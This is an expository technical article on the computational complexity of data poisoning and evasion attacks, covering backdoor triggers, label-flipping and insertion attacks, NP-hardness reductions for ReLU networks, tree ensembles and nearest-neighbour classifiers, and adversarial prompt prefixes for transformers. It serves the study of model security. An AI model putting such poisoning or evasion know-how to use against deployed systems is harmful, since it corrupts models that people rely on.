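# The computational hardness of data poisoning compared with evasion attacks

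## Evasion and poisoning as computational problems

An attacker can interfere with a machine-learning model during or after training. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to the trained model, for example by putting a few stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the finished model makes mistakes, such as misreading unaltered stop signs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for the field, also distinguishes between attacks at the training stage and the deployment stage.

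In both evasion and poisoning, the attacker searches a very large set of possible changes for one that works. Computational complexity theory classifies such searches by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Whether poisoning is the harder search, and by how much, depends on the exact question and the definition of "hard". It looks much harder because the obvious way to learn the effect of changing a data set is to train a model on it.

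### Classifiers, learners and the two attacks

A classifier is a function f that gives every input x one label from a fixed list. Each input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, so researchers can measure the distance between two inputs. They mostly use the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any single number, or the L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance.

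*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses the usual definition of an adversarial example: an input x′ within distance ε of x whose label f(x′) belongs to a set of labels that the attacker will accept, which excludes f(x). The set contains every other label in an untargeted attack and only one label in a targeted attack. The definition doesn't depend on the true label, so if f misclassifies x, an adversarial example may be an input that f classifies correctly. The bound ε stands in for what a human observer would overlook, which Marro and Lombardi acknowledge is a simplification but consider adequate when ε is small enough. An optimal attack, which they call "exact", finds the closest such x′, while a heuristic attack may miss it.

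A learner A is a procedure that turns a training set D, a list of labelled inputs, into a model A(D). For a neural network, the learner adjusts the parameters, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, until the loss, a measure of error on D, is small. An attacker who poisons the data replaces D with a different set D′, and the learner then trains on D′ as usual.

Attackers may have different goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes indiscriminate poisoning, which raises the model's error on ordinary test inputs, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on a few chosen inputs. It treats backdoors as a separate category, in which the model behaves normally until an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels or a pair of sunglasses on a face, and then gives the label that the attacker picked. Mathematically, the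 attacker's goal can be written as a condition G that a model either meets or fails, such as "more than 20% of these 10,000 test images get the wrong label" or "this photograph gets the label *speed limit*."

### What the attacker can change

An evasion attacker can only move the input x, by at most ε. A poisoning attacker's powers vary considerably, and the budget is measured differently for each.

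| Power | What changes | What the budget counts |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels | Some labels; the inputs stay as they were | Labels flipped |
| Inserting examples | New examples join the training set | Examples added, or their share of the whole |
| Deleting examples | Genuine examples disappear | Examples removed |
| Slightly altering examples | Some inputs shift a little; their labels stay correct | Examples altered, and the size of each alteration |
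| Planting a backdoor | Some examples carry the trigger, usually with the attacker's label | Examples carrying the trigger |
| Sending false gradients | The updates that a participant in shared training reports | Participants under the attacker's control |

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as the insertion or modification of training data. Deletion should be listed separately, because removing every snow-covered stop sign from a training set leaves no false record for an inspector to find. Slightly altering examples while keeping their labels correct is called clean-label poisoning, and it matters where people or automatic checks validate the labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both training and test data, since someone has to add the trigger to the input later.

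False gradients fit the scheme least well. In federated learning, many clients train one model together by sending updates to a server, which combines them. A gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. A dishonest client can report a wrong gradient without changing any training example, so Vassilev and colleagues classify the attack as model poisoning. A client can also follow the training protocol but poison its own local data. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that it can do this without direct access to the shared model, which makes the culprit hard to identify.

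A poisoning budget that is a small percentage of the training set can still be a large amount of data. Cinà and colleagues class an attack as small if it affects up to 10% of the training set, which may be reasonable for experiments on standard image collections. But 10% of a training set of 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) is two billion tokens, far more than most attackers could hope to place.

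Complexity results normally assume that the attacker knows the classifier f in evasion, and the data D and the learner A in poisoning. Security researchers call this the white-box setting. Having less information cannot make the attacker's task easier, since an attacker with more could ignore the excess. Hardness in the white-box setting therefore comes from computation, not from secrecy about the model or data.

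### Two yes-or-no questions

Complexity theory works mainly with decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer. The two attacks become:

- Evasion: given a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε, is there an x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) differs from f(x)?
- Poisoning: given a training set D, a budget b and a goal G, is there a data set D′ within budget b of D such that A(D′) satisfies G?

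If we treat the whole training process as a single function that takes a data set and returns a behaviour, poisoning is an evasion attack on that function, with D in place of x and b in place of ε.

Posing the attack as a yes-or-no problem loses little. An attacker who could find the smallest effective change could immediately tell whether it fits the budget, so a proof that the yes-or-no problem is hard also shows that finding an optimal attack is hard. Conversely, an attacker who could quickly decide whether any given budget is enough could find the smallest sufficient budget by binary search. If that budget is between 1 and 1,000 flipped labels, the search takes about ten decisions.

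Counting the possible attacks can show that trying them all will fail, but not whether a cleverer method would succeed. With 1,000 training examples and a budget of exactly ten flipped labels, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible poisoned sets. For evasion, a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each value can move up or down by at most eight levels, it has up to 17 choices, which allows up to some 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images. Judged by these counts alone, evasion would be far harder than poisoning, the reverse of most people's first impression.

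### What "hard" means

Allender, Loui and Regan (2012) define P as the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether two whole numbers share a factor is one such problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, Euclid's method solves it in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits.

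NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A computer can check a proposed setting in one pass, but nobody knows a fast way to find a setting that works for every formula that has one.

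A yes-or-no question is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. One example is "Is this formula true under every setting of its variables?", because a single setting that makes the formula false proves the answer is no. Another is "Does f give the same label to every input within ε of x?", because a single adversarial example proves the answer is no. A robustness certificate is a proof that the answer to the second question is yes. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, and if they are right, robustness certificates cannot always be short.

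A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is an example. A problem is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP, such as deciding whether some tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Marro and Lombardi prove that evasion is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network built from addition, multiplication by constants, and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm if P and NP differ, which is very widely believed but unproven.

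Under the usual assumptions, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, is strictly harder than NP. Its problems have the form "there is a choice such that, for every reply, a checkable condition holds". Marro and Lombardi give an example from the defender's side, which is to decide whether a network's parameters can be set so that every input within ε of x gets the same label. No known algorithm solves the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ in polynomial time, even with instant answers to NP questions.

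Poisoning as stated above has only a "there is", but it gains a "for every" if the goal G contains one. If a backdoor must work on every possible input with the trigger, the question becomes "is there a D′ such that, for every input carrying the trigger, A(D′) gives the attacker's label?", which has the form of a second-level problem. The question does not have that form if the backdoor only has to work on 1,000 listed test images. The wording of G can therefore raise the level a problem naturally belongs to, though a problem with second-level form is not necessarily as hard as the hardest problems at that level.

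### Reductions and their direction

Researchers show that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a fast translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a classic example that starts with a formula made of n clauses, each listing three options of which at least one must hold. Each clause becomes a triangle whose corners are labeled with its three options, and a line joins any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other, such as "p" and "not p". The formula has a satisfying setting exactly when one can pick n corners with no line between any two of them, because each triangle can contribute only one corner and the lines between triangles rule out contradictions. A fast method for picking corners would therefore solve satisfiability, so picking corners is at least as hard.

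To prove poisoning hard, one must translate a known NP-hard problem into a poisoning problem by building a training set from an arbitrary instance of it. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) does this for label flips, starting from vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a small set of points in a network touches every line.

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) considers bagging, in which many sub-classifiers, each trained on a sample of the data, vote on the answer. The attacker alters a limited number of training examples to change as many predictions as possible. The paper rewrites this task as an integer program (an optimisation over whole numbers under linear constraints), notes that integer programming is NP-complete, and concludes that the attack is NP-hard. The attack may well be NP-hard, but this argument does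 not establish it, because the rewriting shows only that a solver for integer programs could also compute the attack. Finding the shortest route between two towns can also be written as an integer program, yet satellite navigation devices solve that problem quickly.

### Approximation and typical cases

A proof of NP-hardness usually concerns the exact optimum, which an attacker seldom needs. An approximation algorithm finds a solution within a stated factor of the best, and this can be much easier. For vertex cover, repeatedly choosing both ends of a line that no chosen point touches yet gives a cover at most twice the smallest possible size. Similarly, if an attacker is able to flip twenty labels, it may not matter that ten would have been enough. Some NP-hard problems can be approximated very closely and others hardly at all, so ruling out good approximate attacks requires a separate,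 stronger proof.

The other gap is between worst-case and average-case hardness. Worst-case running time is the longest time that an algorithm takes on any input of a given size, so a problem can be NP-hard because of a few contrived instances. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they pick the networks their proofs need without asking how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Average-case hardness requires that instances drawn from a stated distribution be hard with high probability. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, since a code that relies on the difficulty of factoring is useless unless the numbers its users draw at random are hard to factor. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) provides evidence against average-case hardness for poisoning, giving polynomial-time attacks on randomly drawn training data that never use a wrong label.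 This is compatible with worst-case NP-hardness, because the two results concern different instances and often different goals.

### The cost of checking one candidate

Checking whether a candidate evasion attack works takes one run of the model on x′. For a candidate poisoning attack, the direct method is to train a model on D′ and then test it.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a forward pass, which runs a language model with N parameters on its input, takes roughly 2N arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total is therefore about 6N per token, or 6ND for the whole training set, where D here is the number of tokens in the set. The estimate leaves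 out some smaller terms that depend on the length of the text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the same two figures for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token.

For a model with N = 10⁹ parameters and D = 2 × 10¹⁰ training tokens, testing one input of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹² operations. Testing one poisoned data set requires 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 6 × 10⁷ times more. On hardware that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, testing the input takes 2 milliseconds and testing the data set takes about 33 hours.

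This ratio equals three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens in the input. It does not depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model increases the computation for both checks in proportion, and only more training data widens the gap. The gap is narrower for an attacker who targets a later, smaller stage of training. If the poisoned data form a fine-tuning set of 10⁷ tokens and the learner goes through it three times, one poisoning check takes 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 90,000 times as many as testing the input.

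This gap in computation does not put poisoning and evasion in different complexity classes. The training compute, 6ND, is polynomial, and so is the compute needed to run the model once. If the learner runs in polynomial time, its random choices are fixed in advance, and G is quick to test, a computer can verify a proposed D′ in polynomial time. Poisoning then belongs to NP, as evasion does. A factor of sixty million matters greatly in practice, but membership in NP does not depend on whether a check takes milliseconds or a day and a half. The argument fails if poisoning is a bilevel program, in which the learner must return the true minimum of its loss, because finding that minimum may itself be intractable.

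Some poisoning attacks can be checked without a training run. For the label-flipping problem for linear classifiers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* uses a classifier, rather than a poisoned data set, as the evidence for a "yes" answer. A single pass over the data can confirm that this classifier gives the target input the required label and disagrees with fewer than a set number of the training labels. Flipping the labels it disagrees with produces a dataset that it fits perfectly, so the check is sufficient, assuming the learner would choose this classifier over others that fit equally well.

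In practice an attacker can also skip the check. Cinà and colleagues observe that fixed triggers take little computation to prepare because the attacker doesn't have to optimise the change to the data, but that they may work less well and be easier to detect. Such an attacker adds the trigger to some examples, releases them, and leaves the training to the victim.

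## The difficulty of finding adversarial examples for a fixed model

Computing an optimal evasion attack takes one division for a linear classifier but is NP-hard for neural networks. The problem is already hard for some classifiers that look simple.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds up the products and a constant b to get a score, w·x + b. It then picks one of two labels by the sign of the score. Inputs with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and an optimal attack moves x to the nearest point on it and then slightly further.

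The L2 distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. The L-infinity distance is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because an attacker who can move each input value by up to ε can move them all in the direction that helps, changing the score by ε times that sum.

For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (3, 4) has a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is 5, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). The absolute weights add up to 7, so the L-infinity distance is 20/7, or about 2.86, and the nearest boundary point is (1/7, 8/7).

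With more inputs, an L-infinity attack needs a smaller change to each number. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 1 and the score is 20, changing each number by about 0.0065 reaches the boundary. With more than two labels, the attacker repeats the calculation for each rival label and keeps the smallest change.

### Nearest neighbours and quadratic classifiers

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training set and gives each input the label of the closest stored point. To change the label of an input z, the attacker needs a shift δ that brings z closer to some point of another class than to every point of z's own class. Once that other point is fixed, each point of z's own class gives a linear condition on δ, because the term ‖z + δ‖² cancels when the two squared distances are compared. Together these conditions define a convex region, and finding the smallest δ in this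 region is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) therefore solves one program for each training point of another class and takes the smallest result. For 10,000 training points in ten equal classes, that means 9,000 programs with 1,000 conditions each. The attack doesn't need a complete map of which training point is closest to each possible input, which would take time exponential in the number of input features. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) extends the method to Mahalanobis distances, which rescale and mix the input features before measuring.

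A degree-2 polynomial threshold function extends a linear classifier by allowing products of two inputs in its score. Marro and Lombardi credit *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) with a polynomial-time algorithm that either proves such a classifier robust or finds an adversarial example. For the L-infinity distance, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this with exactly the same perturbation bound ε in both outcomes unless P = NP.

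A network of points joined by lines shows why. Each point has one input number, and the score is the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all lines. If every number starts at ½, the score is zero. If each can move by up to ½, the score reaches its maximum with every number at 0 or 1, because the sum is convex in each number separately. The score then equals the number of lines that join a 0 to a 1. Deciding whether the score can exceed k is the same as deciding whether some division of the points into two groups cuts more than k lines, which is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut. Awasthi and colleagues include a loss factor in their account of robust learning and find that it can equal 1 (no loss) for linear classifiers but not in general at degree 2.

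The obstacle disappears with the L2 distance. Ataei (2026) notes in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that a standard convex relaxation, which replaces the original problem with an easier one, gives the exact maximum of a quadratic function over a ball.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sends an input x through a series of threshold tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the predicted label. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space. An attacker can defeat a single tree by measuring the distance from x to every box with a different label and choosing the closest, so the computation grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

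Finding adversarial examples for random forests and gradient-boosted trees is hard because these models add up the outputs of many trees. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) prove that finding any input with a positive score is NP-complete, even when the attacker can change the input without limit. Their reduction turns each clause of a logical formula into one tree, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the total number of trees if it is false. With ten clauses, a setting of the variables that satisfies all of them scores 10, while one that violates even a single clause scores at most 9 − 10 = −1.

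An exact attack on an ensemble has to choose one leaf from each tree so that the leaves' boxes all overlap. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common point. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) uses this property to turn the attack into a search for groups of leaves that overlap pairwise. With K trees, n leaves per tree and d input features, the search takes time proportional to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. Three trees with 64 leaves each give 262,144 combinations, and a hundred such trees give about 10¹⁸⁰. But if those hundred trees use only two features, the second bound is about 160 million, which is manageable.

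### A formula as a neural network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a solver for checking properties of ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Marro and Lombardi credit the same work with the proof that checking linear properties of these networks is NP-complete, which their own result extends to evasion. Their reduction starts from 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have three options each. Consider this formula with two clauses:

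(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r)

The construction below combines Marro and Lombardi's starting point and radius with a simpler network from Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026).

1. Give the network one input per variable. Start at x = (½, ½, ½) and allow an L-infinity change of ε = ½, so that the attacker can reach every point of the cube with sides from 0 to 1. A number above ½ stands for "true" and any other number for "false".
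2. Give each option a strength between 0 and 1. The strength of "p" is 2(p − ½) and that of "not p" is 2(½ − p), with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Two ReLUs do this trimming, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) equals t between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it.
3. For each clause, add the strengths of its three options and trim the sum to 1 in the same way.
4. Add the two clause values. The classifier gives the label "yes" if the total exceeds 1.5 and "no" otherwise.

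| Input (p, q, r) | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | yes |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | no |

The starting point has the label "no", so an adversarial example is any point of the cube with the label "yes". If some setting of the variables satisfies the formula, the matching corner of the cube has a total of 2 and is an adversarial example. Conversely, a total above 1.5 requires both clause values to exceed 0.5. Each clause then contains an option with positive strength, and rounding the input makes that option true, so the rounded input satisfies the formula. The input in the last row of the table gets the label "no" even though it rounds to a satisfying setting, but the corner it rounds to gets the label "yes" and is therefore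 an adversarial example.

A formula with n variables and m clauses needs a threshold of m − ½ and, by Wurm's count, 4n + 2m + 1 nodes besides the inputs, which comes to 17 in this example. A computer can construct the network in linear time, so a fast exact attack on ReLU networks would also solve satisfiability quickly.

The same network also works for other distances. In L2, the corners of the cube lie √3/2 ≈ 0.87 from the centre, so we set ε to that value. The attacker can then choose points outside the cube, but this does not help because the rounding argument holds for all real inputs. Marro and Lombardi prove NP-completeness for every Lᵖ distance and for targeted attacks.

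Their own network instead converts inputs to exact 0s and 1s with very steep steps, which requires a minimum gap between different inputs. Their printed formula for "or" has a small error: it outputs 1 even when both inputs are 0. Using another step function defined alongside it fixes the proof.

NP-completeness also requires that a computer can check a proposed attack quickly, which it cannot do if x′ has too many digits. Marro and Lombardi avoid this problem by assuming inputs of fixed size and precision, as in ordinary image files. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) allows any real inputs and supplies a bound on the number of digits, which Katz and colleagues' argument lacked. Once we fix which ReLUs output zero, the network is linear and the search for an adversarial example becomes a linear program, which has a solution with a short description if it has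 any solution.

### Hard networks need not be elaborate

Sälzer and Lange's earlier *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that NP-hardness already holds with a single layer and very few distinct weights, so a network does not have to be large or delicately balanced to be hard to attack.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers random noise added to every weight and constant in the network. If the hard cases relied on exact coincidences among these numbers, noise would destroy them. His proof starts from formulas in which either all clauses can be true together or at least a tenth of them must fail. For m clauses, the network's highest output is then at least m/60 above or below the threshold. When the original weights are at most 1 in size, noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ changes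 the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses. So no method that always answers correctly can run in polynomial expected time on every such noisy network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

The result rules out one reason to dismiss the hardness proofs, but someone still chooses the network before the noise is added. It doesn't cover networks produced by ordinary training, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that these are usually hard.

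### Proving that there is no adversarial example

The two-clause construction also shows how hard it is to prove that a prediction is robust. If no setting satisfies the formula, every point within ε gets the label "no", and a robustness certificate for the starting point proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. Because unsatisfiability is the standard coNP-complete problem, deciding robustness is also coNP-complete, as Marro and Lombardi note.

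An attacker can confirm that (1, 0, 0) works by running the network once, whereas a defender has to rule out every point of the cube. Failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists, but it can be informative in practice. On small image classifiers, the heuristic attacks that Marro and Lombardi ran overestimated the smallest adversarial change by 2% to 5% on average.

### Approximating the smallest change

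Even approximating the smallest adversarial change can be hard. An approximation might give an attacker a change somewhat larger than necessary, or a defender a certificate for somewhat less than the true safe distance. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem for the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the input numbers. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the smallest L1 change for a network with n neurons to within a factor of about ln n. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so such an algorithm could not guarantee even an answer within a factor of nine. The paper also shows that, under the exponential time hypothesis (the assumption that 3SAT needs exponential time), some algorithms slower than polynomial time fail as well.

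A small addition to the two-clause network shows that even approximating the smallest adversarial change is as hard as deciding satisfiability. Adding ReLU(p − 1,000,000) to the total ensures that a huge value of p always produces the label "yes". If the formula is satisfiable, the smallest L-infinity change is still at most ½, and otherwise it is nearly a million. An algorithm accurate to within a factor of a million could therefore tell the two cases apart and decide satisfiability. Using a larger constant in place of 1,000,000 extends the result to any fixed factor.

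The trick depends on putting two very different scales into the same network. Images with 256 brightness levels don't allow this, because the L-infinity distance between two different images is always between 1 and 255 levels. Any successful attack therefore changes the image by at most 255 times the smallest possible change that would succeed, but this guarantee is of little use to an attacker who must stay within eight levels.

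### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads pass information between tokens. For each position, a head computes a weighted average of values from other positions. It scores each of those positions by taking the dot product of the current position's query vector and the other position's key vector. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

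Ataei proves that the products of queries and keys, rather than the softmax, make it hard to find the worst output of an attention head. If the query and keys can all vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard for a single head with only two tokens. Even approximating the worst output is hard once the scores can move by a constant amount. If the query is fixed, each score is linear in its key, and solving an equation in one unknown gives the exact worst case in polynomial time. The exact worst case is also easy to compute when each token can only change to one of a listed set of substitutes. These results cover one head with a linear measure of its output, so the easy cases don't carry over to a complete model with many layers of heads.

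For whole transformers, researchers have mostly studied whether any input at all produces a given output. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always decide this for a common idealised type of transformer. Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable. It is then NP-complete if the problem's size grows with the limit itself, and much harder if the size grows only with the number of digits in the limit.

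The problem is still hard when the precision of the arithmetic is limited instead of the length of the text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any input at all is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The problem is therefore provably intractable, without any assumption about P and NP. It is this hard because a small transformer can describe a set of texts that would need an enormous description in other formalisms.

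An evasion attacker seldom needs to search texts of unlimited length. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) considers the more realistic task of finding one text prefix that makes a transformer give the required answer to every question on a list. If the prefix's length is at most polynomial in the size of the task, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, as is finding an adversarial image for a ReLU network.

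### What decides the difficulty

Many of the models for which adversarial examples are easy to find have few regions to search. A linear classifier with two labels has one region on the other side of its boundary, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier has at most one per training point, and a tree has one per leaf. The attacker can find the nearest point of each region and compare the results. ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) applies the linear formula for the distance to the boundary to them, dividing the score by the length of its gradient. The formula works if the piece around the input x extends far enough to reach the boundary. Otherwise the attacker has to search other pieces, and their number can grow exponentially.

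The choice of distance norm does not affect NP-completeness for ReLU networks, but it can for simpler models. In an ensemble of decision stumps (trees with a single test), an L-infinity attacker can choose the best value for each feature separately. With L1 or L2, the changes to all features count toward a single limit. Suppose crossing three thresholds requires changes of 4, 5 and 6 to separate features and lowers the score by 3, 4 and 6, respectively. An L-infinity limit of 6 allows all three changes, whereas an attacker with an L1 limit of 10 has to find the best combination, here the first and third. This is the knapsack problem, which *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) uses to prove NP-completeness for every finite p above zero.

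An attacker can list all the linear pieces of a shallow network when it has few inputs, but the possible number of pieces grows quickly as inputs are added. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, each neuron switches on at a flat boundary. These boundaries divide the input space into at most 500,501 pieces when there are two inputs, but up to about 2.7 × 10²³ when there are ten. With n neurons per layer, ℓ layers and d inputs, listing the pieces takes time proportional to about n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm substantially improves on this in general.

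Depth can make the search hard even when a network has only one input. Two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to its original length. Fifty such folds in a row produce a function with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, linear pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that, for one-input networks of unlimited depth, finding an input value that gives a positive output is NP-hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that even approximating the lowest output is NP-hard for networks with one input and at most three neurons per layer.

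In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove NP-completeness with four inputs and four neurons per layer when the attacker can choose any point in a box. They encode a long string of bits as one base-4 number that uses only the digits 1 and 3, and the network reads the digits one at a time. Most points in the box contain other digits, so the network uses its fourth value to flag any invalid digit. Without this check, an input that doesn't encode a bit string could be counted as a solution.

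These low-dimensional proofs need numbers with many digits. Four inputs of eight bits each have only 2³² possible combinations, about 4.3 billion, and a computer can try them all on a small network. Precision matters for stumps too, since the knapsack problem is easy when all costs are small whole numbers.

Restricting images to three brightness levels would still leave the exact attack NP-hard when the number of pixels can grow, because the network built from the two-clause formula needs only the values 0, ½ and 1 for each input.

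## Which poisoning problems are NP-hard and which are easy

An optimal poisoning attack can be NP-hard to compute even for a learner as simple as a nearest-neighbour classifier. In other cases, the attacker can compute one in a single pass over the training data. The difficulty depends at least as much on what the attacker may change and how many predictions have to change as on the choice of learner.

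Two of the proofs below start from vertex cover, the problem of choosing few points in a network so that every line touches at least one of them. The nearest-neighbour proof uses independent sets, which are sets of points with no line between any two of them. A set of points is independent exactly when the remaining points form a vertex cover, so finding the largest independent set is equivalent to finding the smallest vertex cover, and both are NP-hard. The examples for three of the learners below use a triangle, where the largest independent set has one point and the smallest vertex cover has two.

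### Inserting a point into a nearest-neighbour classifier

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the most common label among the k closest stored points. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2023) considers an attacker who inserts examples into the training set. The attacker has a list of targets, such as spam emails that should pass as legitimate, and wants as many of them as possible to get the label "+". The paper proves that finding the best attack is NP-hard, even if k = 1 and the attacker can insert only one example.

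Suppose that k = 1 and every stored point has the label "−". A new point with the label "+" captures a target if it lies closer to the target than any stored point does. The positions that capture a target fill a ball around it, with a radius equal to the distance from the target to its closest stored point. The attacker must find a point that lies in as many of these balls as possible.

This is difficult because balls can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. For example, three targets might lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, each 0.55 from its closest stored point. The discs of radius 0.55 around any two targets overlap, but no point lies in all three discs, because even the centre of the triangle is 0.577 from each corner. One inserted point can therefore capture any two of the targets but not all three.

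The proof arranges many such conflicts to match the lines of a network. For a network with d points and m lines, it builds data in d dimensions, with one coordinate for each network point:

1. For each network point i, put a target at 1 on coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, and a stored point at 2 on the same coordinate. The ball around the target has radius 1, and an inserted point x can lie inside it only if xᵢ is positive.
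2. For each line between i and j, put d targets at the same position, with −1 on coordinates i and j and 0 elsewhere. Put a stored point in the same direction, slightly less than twice as far from the origin. The ball then stops just short of the origin, and x can lie inside it only if xᵢ + xⱼ is negative.

An inserted point x cannot capture the targets for an edge and for both of its endpoints, because that would require two positive numbers to have a negative sum. Missing the targets for one edge loses d targets, as many as all the vertices have together. The best x therefore captures the targets for every edge, and the vertices whose targets it also captures form an independent set.

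Conversely, each independent set gives an attack that sets xᵢ to t/2 for the points in the set and to −t for the others, where t is a small positive number. The best attack captures dm + M targets, where M is the size of the largest independent set, so a fast way to compute the most targets an attack can capture would also give M.

The triangle has three vertex targets and nine edge targets. If the stored points for the edges have −(2 − 1/49) on their two coordinates, we can take t = 1/7. The inserted point (1/14, −1/7, −1/7) is then about 0.95 from the target (1, 0, 0), whose closest stored point is at distance 1. It is about 1.380 from the target (−1, −1, 0), whose closest stored point is at about 1.385. It captures one vertex target and all nine edge targets, and no single insertion can capture more than ten targets.

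These constants work for the L² distance. Vartanian and colleagues cover every Lᵖ distance with 1 < p < ∞, and they extend the proof to larger odd k by adding equal numbers of "+" and "−" points at each target. For a budget of several insertions, they use several copies of the construction, which should be far enough apart that no inserted point can serve two of them.

The proof applies only to finding the exact optimum. In the triangle example, an attacker who ignores independent sets and inserts (−1/7, −1/7, −1/7) captures nine targets instead of ten. For a network with m lines, this method always achieves at least m/(m + 1) of the optimum. Vartanian and colleagues do not settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a constant factor of the best single insertion.

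The hardness result also requires the number of dimensions to grow with the network. On a line, the balls are intervals, and an attacker can find the deepest overlap by sorting their endpoints. For any fixed dimension d, Vartanian and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm for the same ball problem that takes time proportional to n^(d+1), if we take n as the number of balls. With 50 targets, that is about 125,000 steps in two dimensions and about 10¹³³⁴ for images with 784 pixels.

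Two versions of the attack are easy in any dimension. If there is a single target, the attacker inserts a point at the target's location, or ⌈k/2⌉ copies of that point if the classifier uses k neighbours and has two labels. To find out whether one insertion can capture every target, the attacker checks whether all the balls share a point, which is a convex problem with fast algorithms. On random data with ten targets, Vartanian and colleagues found that the best single insertion captured 27% of the targets on average in two dimensions and all of them in 32 dimensions, because the added dimensions made all the balls share a point. The worst case still becomes harder to solve as the number of dimensions grows.

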